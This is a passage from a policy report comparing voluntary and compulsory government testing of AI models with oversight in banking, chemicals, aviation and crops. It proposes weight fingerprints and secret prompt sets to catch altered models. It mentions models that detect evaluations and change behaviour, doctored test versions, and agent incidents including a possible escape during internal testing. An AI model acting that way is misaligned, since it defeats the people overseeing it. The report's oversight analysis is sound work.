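With the developer's help, testers could estimate the share of known weaknesses that the developer discloses. For part of an evaluation, they would look for weaknesses before seeing the developer's list, then compare their findings with it. An auditor would check the developer's dated internal records to see which of the testers' findings it already knew about. Suppose the testers find 15 weaknesses, the records show that the developer knew about 10 of them, and 6 of those 10 were on its list. The developer disclosed 60% of the known weaknesses in this sample.

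Ten cases are too few for a precise estimate, so the testers would need to combine several evaluations. The estimate would also be too generous if the developer mainly hid weaknesses that testers were unlikely to find. And the auditor would need to read internal records, which a developer with something to hide would be reluctant to allow.

Comparing what developers disclose over time would help to separate trust from other causes. If developers are candid because they face no penalties, American companies should have disclosed less to CAISI after the government blocked Anthropic's models in June 2026. If they disclosed less to CAISI but remained as open as before with UK AISI, fear of the American government would be a likely explanation. If they disclosed less to both, the cause might instead be commercial pressure or a shortage of staff.

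The most convincing single case would be a developer that volunteered a weakness the testers would probably have missed, and then delayed a profitable release because of it. The accounts OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025 mostly describe flaws the testers found themselves, and neither company mentions delaying a release.

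## How have voluntary oversight programmes worked in other industries?

Governments have been testing AI models for only about three years, too short a time to show whether developers will keep cooperating when doing so becomes expensive. Voluntary oversight has a longer record in banking, chemicals, aviation and agriculture. The four programmes described here had very different results, so comparing them may help explain why some voluntary arrangements work better than others.

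### Five investment banks that could choose their supervisor

In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) created the Consolidated Supervised Entities programme. The SEC already regulated the big investment banks' broker-dealers, the subsidiaries that trade securities, but had no statutory authority over the parent companies. Under the programme, Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley agreed to let the SEC supervise each group as a whole.

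The banks had strong reasons to join, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008). A broker-dealer whose parent accepted supervision could use mathematical models to calculate how much capital it needed, which was more favourable than the standard method. The European Union also required American groups to show that a US regulator supervised them as a whole, or face significant restrictions on their European business. In return, each bank had to hold capital worth at least 10% of its risk-weighted assets and enough liquid funds to survive a year without unsecured borrowing. It also had to report regularly and let the SEC examine its books, but it could leave the programme at any time.

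Bear Stearns met the capital and liquidity requirements until its collapse in March 2008. It had to keep $5 billion in liquid assets, and early that month it had $21 billion. But the requirements were based on the assumption that a bank with good collateral could always borrow against it, and within a week lenders were refusing to lend even against good collateral. JP Morgan bought the bank with support from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. In September Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, Merrill Lynch agreed to a takeover, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley moved to the Federal Reserve's supervision. The SEC then closed the programme.

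In *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program*, SEC chairman Cox (2008) blamed the programme's design, saying that "voluntary regulation does not work". He argued that the banks' freedom to leave had diminished the programme's mandate, and that the Inspector General's main findings reflected the SEC's lack of legal authority.

Much of the evidence points to weak supervision instead. SEC staff knew that Bear Stearns was accumulating mortgage securities beyond its internal limits, and that its assets were about 33 times its capital, but they did not make it reduce its mortgage holdings or its leverage. The SEC admitted four of the five banks before it had finished inspecting them. After admitting Bear Stearns in 2005, it never inspected the whole firm again.

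Cox's successor, Schapiro, described similar failings at Lehman Brothers in *Testimony Concerning the Lehman Brothers Examiner's Report* (2010). She said the programme had about 21 staff when it closed, 10 of whom monitored the banks. The SEC did not audit Lehman's balance sheet and relied on figures from the bank's management and auditors, so it did not know that Lehman was temporarily moving tens of billions of dollars of assets off its books at the end of each reporting period. Lehman also reported $41 billion in liquid funds without disclosing that it had already pledged more than $15 billion of them to others, according to Courthouse News.

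A supervisor with full legal powers would probably have passed Bear Stearns too if it had used the same risk models. The SEC had modelled the voluntary programme's standards on those for commercial banks, which had no choice about being supervised. Cox told the Inspector General that risk models throughout the American banking system had left out a mortgage collapse on the scale of 2008. Nor did compulsory rules guarantee close supervision. The same SEC division also administered a compulsory rule under which certain broker-dealers had to file information about risks in their wider groups. Nearly a third of them failed to file, and the division did not enforce the rule. It reviewed in depth the filings of only 6 of the 146 firms that complied.

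The SEC may still have been more timid because the programme was voluntary. But a bank that left would presumably have lost its favourable capital treatment and risked trouble in Europe, so the SEC had something to threaten it with. Anton Valukas, the court-appointed examiner of Lehman's bankruptcy, said the SEC could have used the programme to compel Lehman to act. Schapiro conceded the agency could have pushed the limits of its authority further.

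All five banks joined the programme, so there was no similar bank outside it to compare them with, and the financial crisis affected the whole industry. The SEC Office of Inspector General audited the SEC's work afterwards and explicitly did not claim that poor oversight caused Bear Stearns to collapse. The case shows that voluntary supervision can fail badly, but Cox's statement goes further than the audit supports.

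### Did Responsible Care make chemical companies cleaner?

The American chemical industry created its own programme, Responsible Care, in 1989. Public opinion had turned against the industry after several accidents, especially the 1984 disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. The Chemical Manufacturers Association required all its members to adopt six codes on matters such as pollution, transport and emergency planning. A company could leave the programme by giving up its membership.

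The codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on emissions. Each company chose its own targets, assessed its own progress and sent the association an annual report signed by its chief executive. Nobody outside the company had to verify the report. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so when *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) examined the results. One of the association's board members described the approach as gentle, with no force behind it.

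King and Lenox could measure those results because federal law required factories to report their toxic emissions, whether or not they belonged to the programme. They combined the reports for 1987 to 1996 with data on each plant's size, covering 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, because a pound of arsenic is far more dangerous than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size, product type and the year, and measured how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

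Companies were more likely to be members if they polluted more than others in the same line of business, were large, had well-known names or worked in dirtier parts of the industry. King and Lenox suggest that poor performers had the most to gain, both from other members' advice and from appearing responsible. Membership could create a "smoke screen" that made it harder for outsiders to tell a careful company from a careless one.

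They found no evidence that members improved faster. In one analysis, members improved significantly more slowly than non-members, relative to others in their part of the industry. In another, which controlled for permanent differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. The second analysis relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period (membership grew only from 130 to 160 between 1990 and 1996), so it is weak evidence against either a benefit or a harm.

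The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the decade, so a report on members alone could have made Responsible Care look like a great success. King and Lenox found that non-members began to improve faster after 1990, while members kept improving at about the same pace as before. They suggest the programme may have helped indirectly by drawing public attention to companies outside it. They also acknowledge that members may have looked dirtier because those companies reported their emissions more carefully, and that the study's models explained little of the variation in improvement.

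Later research qualified this result but did not overturn it. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), Gamper-Rabindran and Finger compared members' plants with statistically similar plants outside the programme, using data up to 2001. They estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%. But in a companion study, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), they estimated that membership reduced the likelihood of an accident by about two thirds. This may be because accidents damage an industry's reputation immediately, and Responsible Care existed largely to protect that reputation. A programme can evidently help with one hazard and fail with another, so a single verdict on it may be misleading.

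By 2002 the industry had replaced the codes with a management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification, according to a reply to the research in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The results up to 2001 predate these changes, so they don't show how well the stricter version worked. King came to think that self-regulation works better when outsiders can pressure members and third parties check compliance, as he explains in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*.

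### Why pilots report their own mistakes

The Aviation Safety Reporting System collects reports of incidents and hazards from pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American civil aviation, pays for it, but the space agency NASA has run it since it began on 15 April 1976. Pilots who reported their mistakes directly to the FAA would be admitting them to the body that can suspend their licences. NASA has no power to punish them, and *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting* describes it as an honest broker between the two sides.

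The programme has no membership, so each person decides whether to report each incident and does not need an employer's permission. NASA keeps the reporter's identity confidential, and the FAA gives limited immunity. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the FAA will generally not fine her or suspend her licence, though it may still record the violation. The immunity does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or anyone the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years.

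NASA's analysts look for hazards that a single airline might miss. They alert people who can fix a problem, and share what they learn through newsletters, research and a database of anonymised reports, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. They cannot order anyone to act on an alert. *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* reports that a joint FAA and NASA evaluation found the programme needed improvement, and identifies the limits set by immunity and confidentiality as major constraints on progress. This is presumably because the promises that persuade people to report also restrict how far anyone can follow up.

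The number of reports grew from about 3,000 to 32,000 a year, which is good evidence that people in aviation trust the programme enough to use it. It does not show that flying became safer or more dangerous, because

number of reports = number of incidents × share of incidents reported.

SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, an article in an aviation safety reference work, advises caution about statistics based on how often reports occur, because the share of incidents that people report can change. If 1,000 incidents occur in one year and people report 5% of them, there will be 50 reports. If improvements cut incidents to 800 the next year but people report 10%, there will be 80 reports, a rise of 60% even though incidents fell by 20%. NASA (2017) presents ASRS as a way to learn and to detect "weak" signals of danger, not as a tool for enforcement.

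There is also no control group for measuring how many accidents the programme has prevented. American airlines have become far safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and navigation have improved too.

The reporting system is voluntary, but most aviation safety rules are compulsory. The FAA certifies aircraft designs, licenses pilots and inspects airlines whether or not anybody files a report. Its enforcement powers also give pilots one of their main reasons to report, because immunity is worth having only if the FAA could otherwise impose a penalty.

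### Genetically engineered crops and the nearly complete consultation

Since 1992 the FDA has invited developers of genetically engineered crops to consult it before selling food made from them. The programme is voluntary, and almost all developers have taken part. A developer submits a summary of its own safety and nutrition tests, and FDA scientists ask questions about it. If the answers satisfy them, the agency sends a letter stating that it has no further questions and reminding the company that it is legally responsible for selling safe food. The letter is not an approval. A developer can withdraw from a consultation, and no law requires it to complete one before selling the crop.

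The FDA has long said that, as far as it knows, every developer of an engineered crop on the American food market completed a consultation first. This claim is easier to check than a similar one about AI models would be. For most of the programme's history, developers had to notify the Department of Agriculture or get its permission before field-testing an engineered crop, so outsiders could compare the crops companies were growing with the FDA's published list of completed consultations. The comparison is less reliable for newer gene-edited plants, some of which fall outside the older rules.

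Consultation is voluntary, but a developer that skipped it would be taking a considerable commercial and legal risk. Food companies and grain traders do not want to buy a crop that might lead to a recall, and a completed consultation reassures them. The FDA can act against food that is unsafe or contains an additive that lacks the required approval, so a company would rather learn about a problem before millions of people have eaten the product. A large developer also has many future crops to sell and would gain little from antagonising the agency over one of them.

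Critics focus on the data the FDA relies on. The agency does not test the crops itself, and developers usually send it summaries instead of the raw results. In *Genetically Modified Foods* (2002), the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor of federal agencies, reported that experts considered the range of safety tests adequate. But it recommended that the FDA obtain raw data from some companies at random, to verify that their summaries were accurate and complete, and that it explain its conclusions more fully.

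*Holes in the Biotech Safety Net* (Gurian-Sherman, 2003), a report by the consumer group Center for Science in the Public Interest, examined 14 of the developers' submissions to the FDA. The FDA had requested more information in six cases, and in three of those the developer did not provide it. The sample is small, but it shows that a developer can take part in a consultation without cooperating fully. In 2001 the FDA proposed requiring developers to notify it at least 120 days before a crop went on sale, but it never finalised the rule.

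In *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), a committee of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found no substantiated evidence that foods from the engineered crops then on sale were riskier to human health than foods from conventional crops. But this finding doesn't show how much the consultations contributed, because the crops might have been just as safe without them. Because participation is nearly complete, there are also few engineered crops that skipped consultation to compare with those that went through it.

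### Five features compared

The table sets these programmes beside voluntary AI testing. The entries for Responsible Care describe its original form, before third-party verification.

| | Investment banks | Responsible Care | Aviation reporting | Engineered crops | Voluntary AI testing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is participation public? | Yes | Yes | No; reporters' names are confidential | Yes, for completed consultations | Most agreements are; many submissions are not |
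| Is exit costly? | Yes; loss of favourable capital treatment | Somewhat; loss of trade association membership | Not reporting means no immunity for that incident | Yes; buyers may refuse the crop | Somewhat; bad publicity and loss of expert help |
| Are there sanctions in the background? | Limited, and little used | Expulsion, never used by 2000 | Yes; fines and suspended licences | Yes; action against unsafe food | Unpredictable government pressure |
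| Does the overseer check the data itself? | Partly; inspections but no audit of accounts | No | Only to a limited extent | It reviews summaries but runs no tests | Yes, for the model and hazards tested |
| Do outsiders see results? | Very little | Not companies' self-assessments | Yes, without names | Conclusions and summaries, but not all data | Often in Britain; seldom for American models in the US |

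These cases are too few to show which feature matters most, and their measures of success differ. Chemical emissions and bank failures are outcomes, whereas the number of pilots' reports and the share of crops covered only measure participation. The table is more useful for checking whether a lesson from another industry applies to AI.

AI testing compares best with these other programmes in how it checks data. UK AISI and CAISI run their own tests on the model, while the FDA reads a developer's summary and the SEC accepted a bank's figures. A developer could not simply report a better score, so to mislead the testers it would have to supply an unrepresentative model or conceal something outside the test. But the testers still take some things on trust, and Lehman shows the risk of that, because its total liquid funds looked impressive until someone checked how much was really available.

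Bear Stearns also shows that a passing result can mislead when everyone makes the same wrong assumption. The bank passed because the SEC had not required it to prepare for losing secured borrowing. An AI model could likewise pass every test for cyber and biological hazards and still be dangerous in a way the testers had not considered. The mistake could take longer to discover with a model, because a dangerous capability may stay hidden until somebody uses it, whereas a bank that runs out of money fails publicly within days.

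In what the public can see, AI testing is closer to Responsible Care than to the crop consultations. As with membership of the chemical association, people know that a developer has signed an agreement but usually not what it did afterwards. Dirtier chemical companies were more likely to join Responsible Care, which is a reason not to treat an AI testing agreement as a mark of safety. But the more careless AI developers may not be the first to sign, because an agreement with CAISI exposes their models to outside experts, while Responsible Care was run by the chemical industry and never checked its members' work.

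The FDA's list of completed consultations resembles the register of submitted models suggested earlier, but crops are easier to register than AI models. A new crop variety takes years to develop, grows in a field where officials can inspect it, and stays much the same after it goes on sale. None of this is true of an AI model. Even if every developer of a released model volunteered, as crop developers apparently have, a list of released products would leave out developers' internal use of models.

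Aviation reporting differs most from voluntary AI testing in how it handles penalties. Defenders of voluntary testing argue that developers are more candid when candour goes unpunished, and pilots' behaviour supports them. But pilots know in advance which penalty a report will spare them. AI developers have no such assurance, especially since the US government blocked two of Anthropic's models. Anonymity would also be hard to arrange. NASA can remove a pilot's name from a report, and there are many thousands of pilots, but readers could often guess which of six major AI developers had built a model with an unusual flaw. NASA's system would be a better precedent for letting AI companies' employees report hazards in confidence, which they could do without their employer's consent.

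Nuclear power is another useful comparison, because its programme also involved a small number of companies. American operators inspect one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry set up. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees that judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission backed the institute, which twice gave the commission its own assessments. In one of those cases, the commission ordered a shutdown. Regulation also limited competition between the operators, whereas the leading AI developers compete fiercely.

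What a participant loses by leaving depends on what the overseer offers. The SEC could offer the banks lower capital requirements and help with access to Europe, and the FDA's letter makes a crop easier to sell. CAISI offers mainly expertise, and developers can sell a model without it. But the SEC's experience suggests that giving participants more to lose by leaving would achieve little by itself, because the overseer must also be willing to confront a participant that wants to stay.

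Public results let outsiders check whether a programme works. King and Lenox could test the chemical industry's claims only because a separate law required companies both inside and outside Responsible Care to report their emissions, much as the FDA's complete file revealed the missing antidepressant trials. There is no comparable record of both the AI models that governments have tested and those they have not. If developers in the voluntary programme became safer over the next five years, outsiders could not tell whether testing had helped or whether the whole industry had improved at the same rate.

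## Which of these weaknesses would legal powers remove?

A government that could compel testing would get models that developers would rather withhold, but its tests would be no better at finding dangerous capabilities. In the earlier example where developers held back dangerous models, they withheld 120 of the 200, and the test missed 16 of the 80 they submitted, so 136 went undetected. If a law made developers submit all 200 and the test still missed one in five, 40 would go undetected.

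The table applies the same distinction to the other gaps.

| Gap | Would better voluntary terms close it? | Would legal powers close it? | What would remain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developers choose whether to take part | Partly; a public register would expose refusals | Mostly | Developers below a legal threshold or out of the law's reach |
| Developers choose which models to submit | Partly; a register would show what they left out | Mostly, for models the government knows about | Undisclosed internal models |
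| Developers choose the version | Partly; fingerprints and retesting | Partly; a right to the weights | Special test versions; later updates |
| Developers control the timing | Mostly; a fixed minimum window | Yes, if the law sets a period | Models that change faster than testers can work |
| Nobody has to act on a finding | No | Yes, if the law lets officials restrict release | Officials' judgement and nerve |
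| Results stay unpublished | Mostly; publication rights agreed in advance | Only if the law requires publication | Details too dangerous to publish |
| Developers can withdraw access | Partly; a notice period | Yes, while the law lasts and officials use it | Political changes |
| Tests miss capabilities | No | No | Sensitivity still below 100% |
| Testers lack expertise | No | No | A need for money and recruitment |

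Defenders of voluntary testing would dispute the second row, because developers under compulsion might help the testers less and so make the tests less sensitive. Let *q* be the share of dangerous models that developers submit voluntarily, *s* the test's sensitivity when they cooperate, and *s*′ its sensitivity under compulsion. If every developer obeys the law, compulsion catches more dangerous models when

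*s*′ > *qs*.

If developers voluntarily submit 40% of dangerous models (*q*) and testing has a sensitivity of 0.8 (*s*), compulsion catches more dangerous models unless it reduces sensitivity below 0.32, which would be a very large loss. If developers already submit 90%, compulsion catches fewer once sensitivity falls below 0.72. The case for compulsion therefore depends heavily on what share of dangerous models developers now withhold, which the public record does not show.

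Several other entries depend on what a particular law contains.

### What European law allows

The European Union has the strongest powers now in force. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on companies that provide general-purpose models. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

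The Commission can start by requesting documents and information under Article 91. If that information is insufficient, *Article 92*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, allows its AI Office to evaluate a model to check whether the company is complying with the Act. The office may also evaluate the most capable models to investigate systemic (Union-wide) risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out these evaluations.

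After an evaluation, the Commission can ask the company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (*Article 93*, same European Commission edition). If the company offers to reduce the risk itself, the Commission can make that offer legally binding, whereas American testers have no comparable power.

The access is also deeper, at least on paper, than any that OpenAI or Anthropic described giving governments in 2025. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the European Commission to demand a model's weights, access to the infrastructure that runs it, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while using it. Access can include everything the company's own employees have. The company must not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission can make it switch off any logging that would reveal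 what the evaluators did.

These powers do less to remove selection effects. The Act does not require developers to submit every model to the AI Office before release, so the Office has to choose which ones to evaluate. It has no obvious motive to avoid dangerous models, but it can overlook one. The models it evaluates will also not be representative of the rest.

Articles 92 and 93 do not require publication of an evaluation's findings either, and the implementing regulation restricts the disclosure of business secrets. The public could therefore learn less from a compulsory European evaluation than from UK AISI's voluntary tests of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra.

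In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, but it must first make a preliminary finding that the company has infringed the Act. A developer that followed every rule but still built a dangerous model might therefore escape an emergency ban, although the Commission could still request measures under Article 93.

### How the Commission has used its powers

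Before August 2026 the Commission also relied on consent, and it got less access to Claude Mythos Preview than Britain did. UK AISI tested the model in April. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reported that by May the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about the model without getting access. OpenAI, by contrast, had volunteered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. A spokesman would not say whether the Commission had asked for Mythos, so this may not have been a refusal. It still shows that two governments can get very different access to the same model under a voluntary system.

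The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August and describes two sets. One covered security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data.

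In November, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Portuguese journalists that all the companies that received the safety questions had replied. *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, in Diário de Notícias, reported that the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's break-ins on 6 November. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed.

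Virkkunen said that companies must report such incidents and that the Commission had received reports but still lacked a full picture. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. A legal duty to report cannot provide information that the company does not have.

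Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes during internal testing. Many of the Act's duties concern models on the European market, and a checkpoint in an internal test may not have reached that market. If the Act does not cover such models, the EU's powers have the same gap as Executive Order 14409's 30-day window, which misses most internal use.

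Public accounts up to early December mention requests for information but no compulsory evaluation, market restriction or fine. In an open letter to EU leaders, three non-profit organisations and several researchers called for the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, removal from the market and fines (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They also complained that the Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing use and test results.

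Four months is too short to judge the powers. The Commission may get fuller answers simply because companies know it can evaluate their models, but the published record does not yet show whether that has happened.

### Audits in Illinois and compulsory testing in Congress

Illinois has chosen audits by private firms instead of government tests. Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on 7 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. From 1 January 2028, developers of the most advanced models must hire an independent auditor every year if they earned more than $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the bill the first state law to require such audits.

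The auditor performs an "independent audit of compliance", in the statute's words as quoted by DLA Piper (2026). Each developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and the auditor checks whether the developer meets the law's requirements for it. The framework must address risks from the developer's internal use of models, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, so the audit could cover risks that a pre-release test would miss. But an auditor could confirm that a developer followed its procedures without testing whether a model can help make a weapon.

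The Illinois law does better on publication. A redacted audit report must be published within 30 days, according to a summary of the law by Carahsoft, a technology supplier to governments. By the time they deploy a new or substantially modified model, developers must also publish a report that includes how far outside evaluators were involved, so a developer that had used none would have to disclose that.

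The penalties are small. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a developer with a turnover of $20 billion, $3 million is 0.015% of turnover, while a 3% fine under the European Act would be $600 million.

US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed making government testing compulsory. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, introduced on 29 September 2025, would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for any system trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. On request, developers would have to hand over code, training data, weights and details of how they trained the model. A developer that did not take part could not release its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. Refusing for two months would therefore cost at least $60 million, twice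 what a refusal saved in the earlier example.

The bill would make participation compulsory by barring developers that do not take part from releasing their models, but it would not bar the release of models that do badly in the tests. The department would give each developer a formal report and recommend ways to contain the risks. Within 360 days it would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which could include licensing. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, so the bill is mainly a way to gather evidence for later rules. The testing would be partly classified, and the bill would not require anyone to publish results for each model.

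Congress has not passed the bill. The Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee, and Senator Marsha Blackburn became a cosponsor in March 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026). Bill trackers differ on what happened next. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* showed no action after the referral as of June, but The Lobby News' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists a hearing in a different committee. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reports that the two senators were pressing in September for a vote on "their AI bill", which may be this one. The bill will lapse unless it becomes law before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

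Other proposals would go further than the 2024 bills to codify voluntary testing. The House's Frontier Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Senate negotiators have discussed letting the secretary send government auditors to test products, with federal courts involved if the government wanted to block a release. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) described that plan as unlikely to become law, because President Trump had suggested he would not sign new rules.

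### Could a president order testing without Congress?

Ball and Frazier doubt it. The statute most likely to support such an order is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress passed so that the government could obtain national defence supplies in an emergency. Its Title I lets the president make companies accept and prioritise defence contracts. Title III provides incentives, such as loan guarantees, for producing critical goods. Neither title is much help in inspecting a commercial AI model that has little connection to a specific defence programme.

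Title VII is closer, because it lets the government gather information from companies, including by inspecting their books, records and property. Ball and Frazier reply that the government normally uses this power to find weak points in supply chains, and that Congress meant it to help administer the rest of the statute. They also dismiss the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Communications Act of 1934, because using either to make American companies submit to review would require interpretations that courts would probably reject.

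The Biden administration took a broader view. Its 2023 executive order relied on the Defense Production Act to impose testing requirements on developers. President Trump rescinded the order in 2025, apparently before any court had ruled on whether the Act allowed this. The order suggests that government lawyers thought the Act could cover AI testing, but judges might not have agreed. A court might accept a demand for the results of tests a company has already run but reject a demand for the model itself, because the demand for results fits a power to inspect records better.

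In September 2026 Trump also said that existing powers were adequate to regulate and prosecute technology companies, Reuters reported. He was arguing against new legislation, and Reuters cited no statute that would support compulsory testing. His administration had blocked two of Anthropic's models for nearly three weeks that summer, so officials can evidently stop a release in some circumstances. However, the power to stop one product on national security grounds is different from a power to test every advanced model.

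These objections concern what a president can do alone. Congress could create a testing power by statute, as the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would.

### Volkswagen passed compulsory tests

A legal duty to submit a product for testing doesn't ensure that the product behaves normally during the test. American law required Volkswagen's diesel cars to meet emissions limits before the company could sell them, and for years they appeared to do so. The cars' software detected laboratory tests from signals such as speed and steering wheel position, and turned the pollution controls fully on. The US Environmental Protection Agency said in 2015 that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides in ordinary driving.

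Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by measuring cars' emissions on the road with portable equipment. Volkswagen offered regulators other explanations for more than a year. It admitted installing the software in September 2015, after the EPA and California's regulator made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an adequate explanation.

Compulsory testing failed to detect Volkswagen's deception, which independent researchers found by measuring the cars in normal use. But only the regulators could make the company explain itself, because they controlled whether it could sell next year's cars. A voluntary AI tester could likewise compare the model it received with the one on sale, but if the two differed, it could not threaten to block sales to get an explanation.

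No developer is known to have given a government tester a doctored model. If one did, the deception could be harder to detect than Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. Testers who bought ordinary access to the released model could not simply repeat the dangerous tasks, because its safeguards would hide what it could do without them.

An AI model may also behave differently in tests without any engineer intending it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) notes that recent models can detect an evaluation and adjust their behaviour, and argues that full access to their weights and training logs does not solve the problem. A law that punishes companies for deceiving testers can't stop a model from recognising a test. Addressing this requires better testing methods, whether or not participation is compulsory.

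### Thresholds and inexpert regulators

Any law that covers only some developers gives the others a reason to stay outside it. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, a developer could train a model with slightly less than the threshold of 10^26 operations and then improve it with better tools. A fixed threshold also becomes less useful as methods improve, even if no developer tries to avoid the law. If progress cut the computing needed for a given capability by two thirds a year, a capability that takes 2 × 10^26 operations today would take about 2.2 × 10^25 in two years, well below the threshold. The secretary of energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution.

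Illinois's revenue threshold leaves out different companies. A new laboratory with billions from investors but few customers would not need an audit, even if its model were the most capable in the world. Researchers could look for avoidance by counting models just below and just above each threshold. An unusual cluster just below would suggest that developers were deliberately staying under it, as taxpayers sometimes keep their income just below the next tax band.

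A regulator may also obtain a model and fail to understand it. Rost argues that oversight requires an overseer that can independently evaluate what it oversees, and that this becomes harder as systems grow more capable. His comparison includes the FDA, whose accountability he rates as strong. By early 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI, but most of them do one narrow task that its reviewers can assess, and none used generative AI. The ratings are Rost's own judgement, and he acknowledges that his six cases cannot separate the effect of more capable systems from the effect of weaker institutions.

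Official approval may make this worse, because customers could treat it as more than a test result. A hospital or a bank might check a model less carefully if it had a government certificate, even though the certificate would not make a weak test more sensitive. Officials could also make the opposite mistake and block a harmless model because they did not understand it.

Legal powers can help a government build expertise by letting evaluators learn from models they could not otherwise examine, but the government still has to recruit its first evaluators. According to Mätzler, the EU's AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. The Office can also hire outside experts, but its rules require it to consider whether an expert has had a contract with any provider in the previous 12 months. This protects independence but, like a cooling-off period, narrows the choice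 of experts.

### Terms that need no statute

Governments could improve voluntary testing by offering every developer the same published contract. Brundage and colleagues recommend standardised terms for private audits to stop companies shopping for a favourable auditor. A standard government contract would similarly make it harder for a developer to negotiate weaker terms in private.

The contract could commit each developer to the public register described earlier, including for models it uses only internally. An entry such as "requested, not supplied" would expose a refusal. The register would still rely on developers to list models that nobody outside knew about, though employees could report some omissions through a confidential channel.

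A cryptographic fingerprint could show whether a developer released the version that the testers examined. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing a single weight changes the string, and there is no known practical way to construct a different file that produces the same one under a modern hash function. The procedure would have three steps:

1. Before the test, the developer calculates the fingerprint of the weights and gives it to the testers.
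2. At release, it calculates the fingerprint of the weights on its servers.
3. An inspector checks some of those servers without notice and compares the strings.

Without the third step, the developer could report the old string again. The method produces false alarms, because developers often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, which changes the fingerprint even if the model's behaviour barely changes. They would have to record the compression so that an inspector could repeat it. The system prompt and filters need their own fingerprints, since the safeguards could differ even if the weights are identical.

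Testers without access to the servers could compare behaviour instead. They would keep a secret set of harmless prompts, put them to the model during the test and again after release, and look for differences. If a change to the model affects a share *f* of such prompts, *n* prompts will reveal it with probability

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

If a change affects 1% of prompts, testing 300 prompts gives a 95% chance of detecting it. This assumes the testers can tell a real change from the ordinary variation in a model's answers, which may require asking each question many times. A developer could also have legitimate reasons for the change, so testers should ask about any difference and test again before anyone alleges deception.

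The developer should not decide when a model is retested. The contract could require a new submission after further training beyond an agreed amount, new access to tools, or a marked change in the score on the short automated test suggested earlier. Illinois requires a new report after a model is "substantially modified", which leaves more room for dispute.

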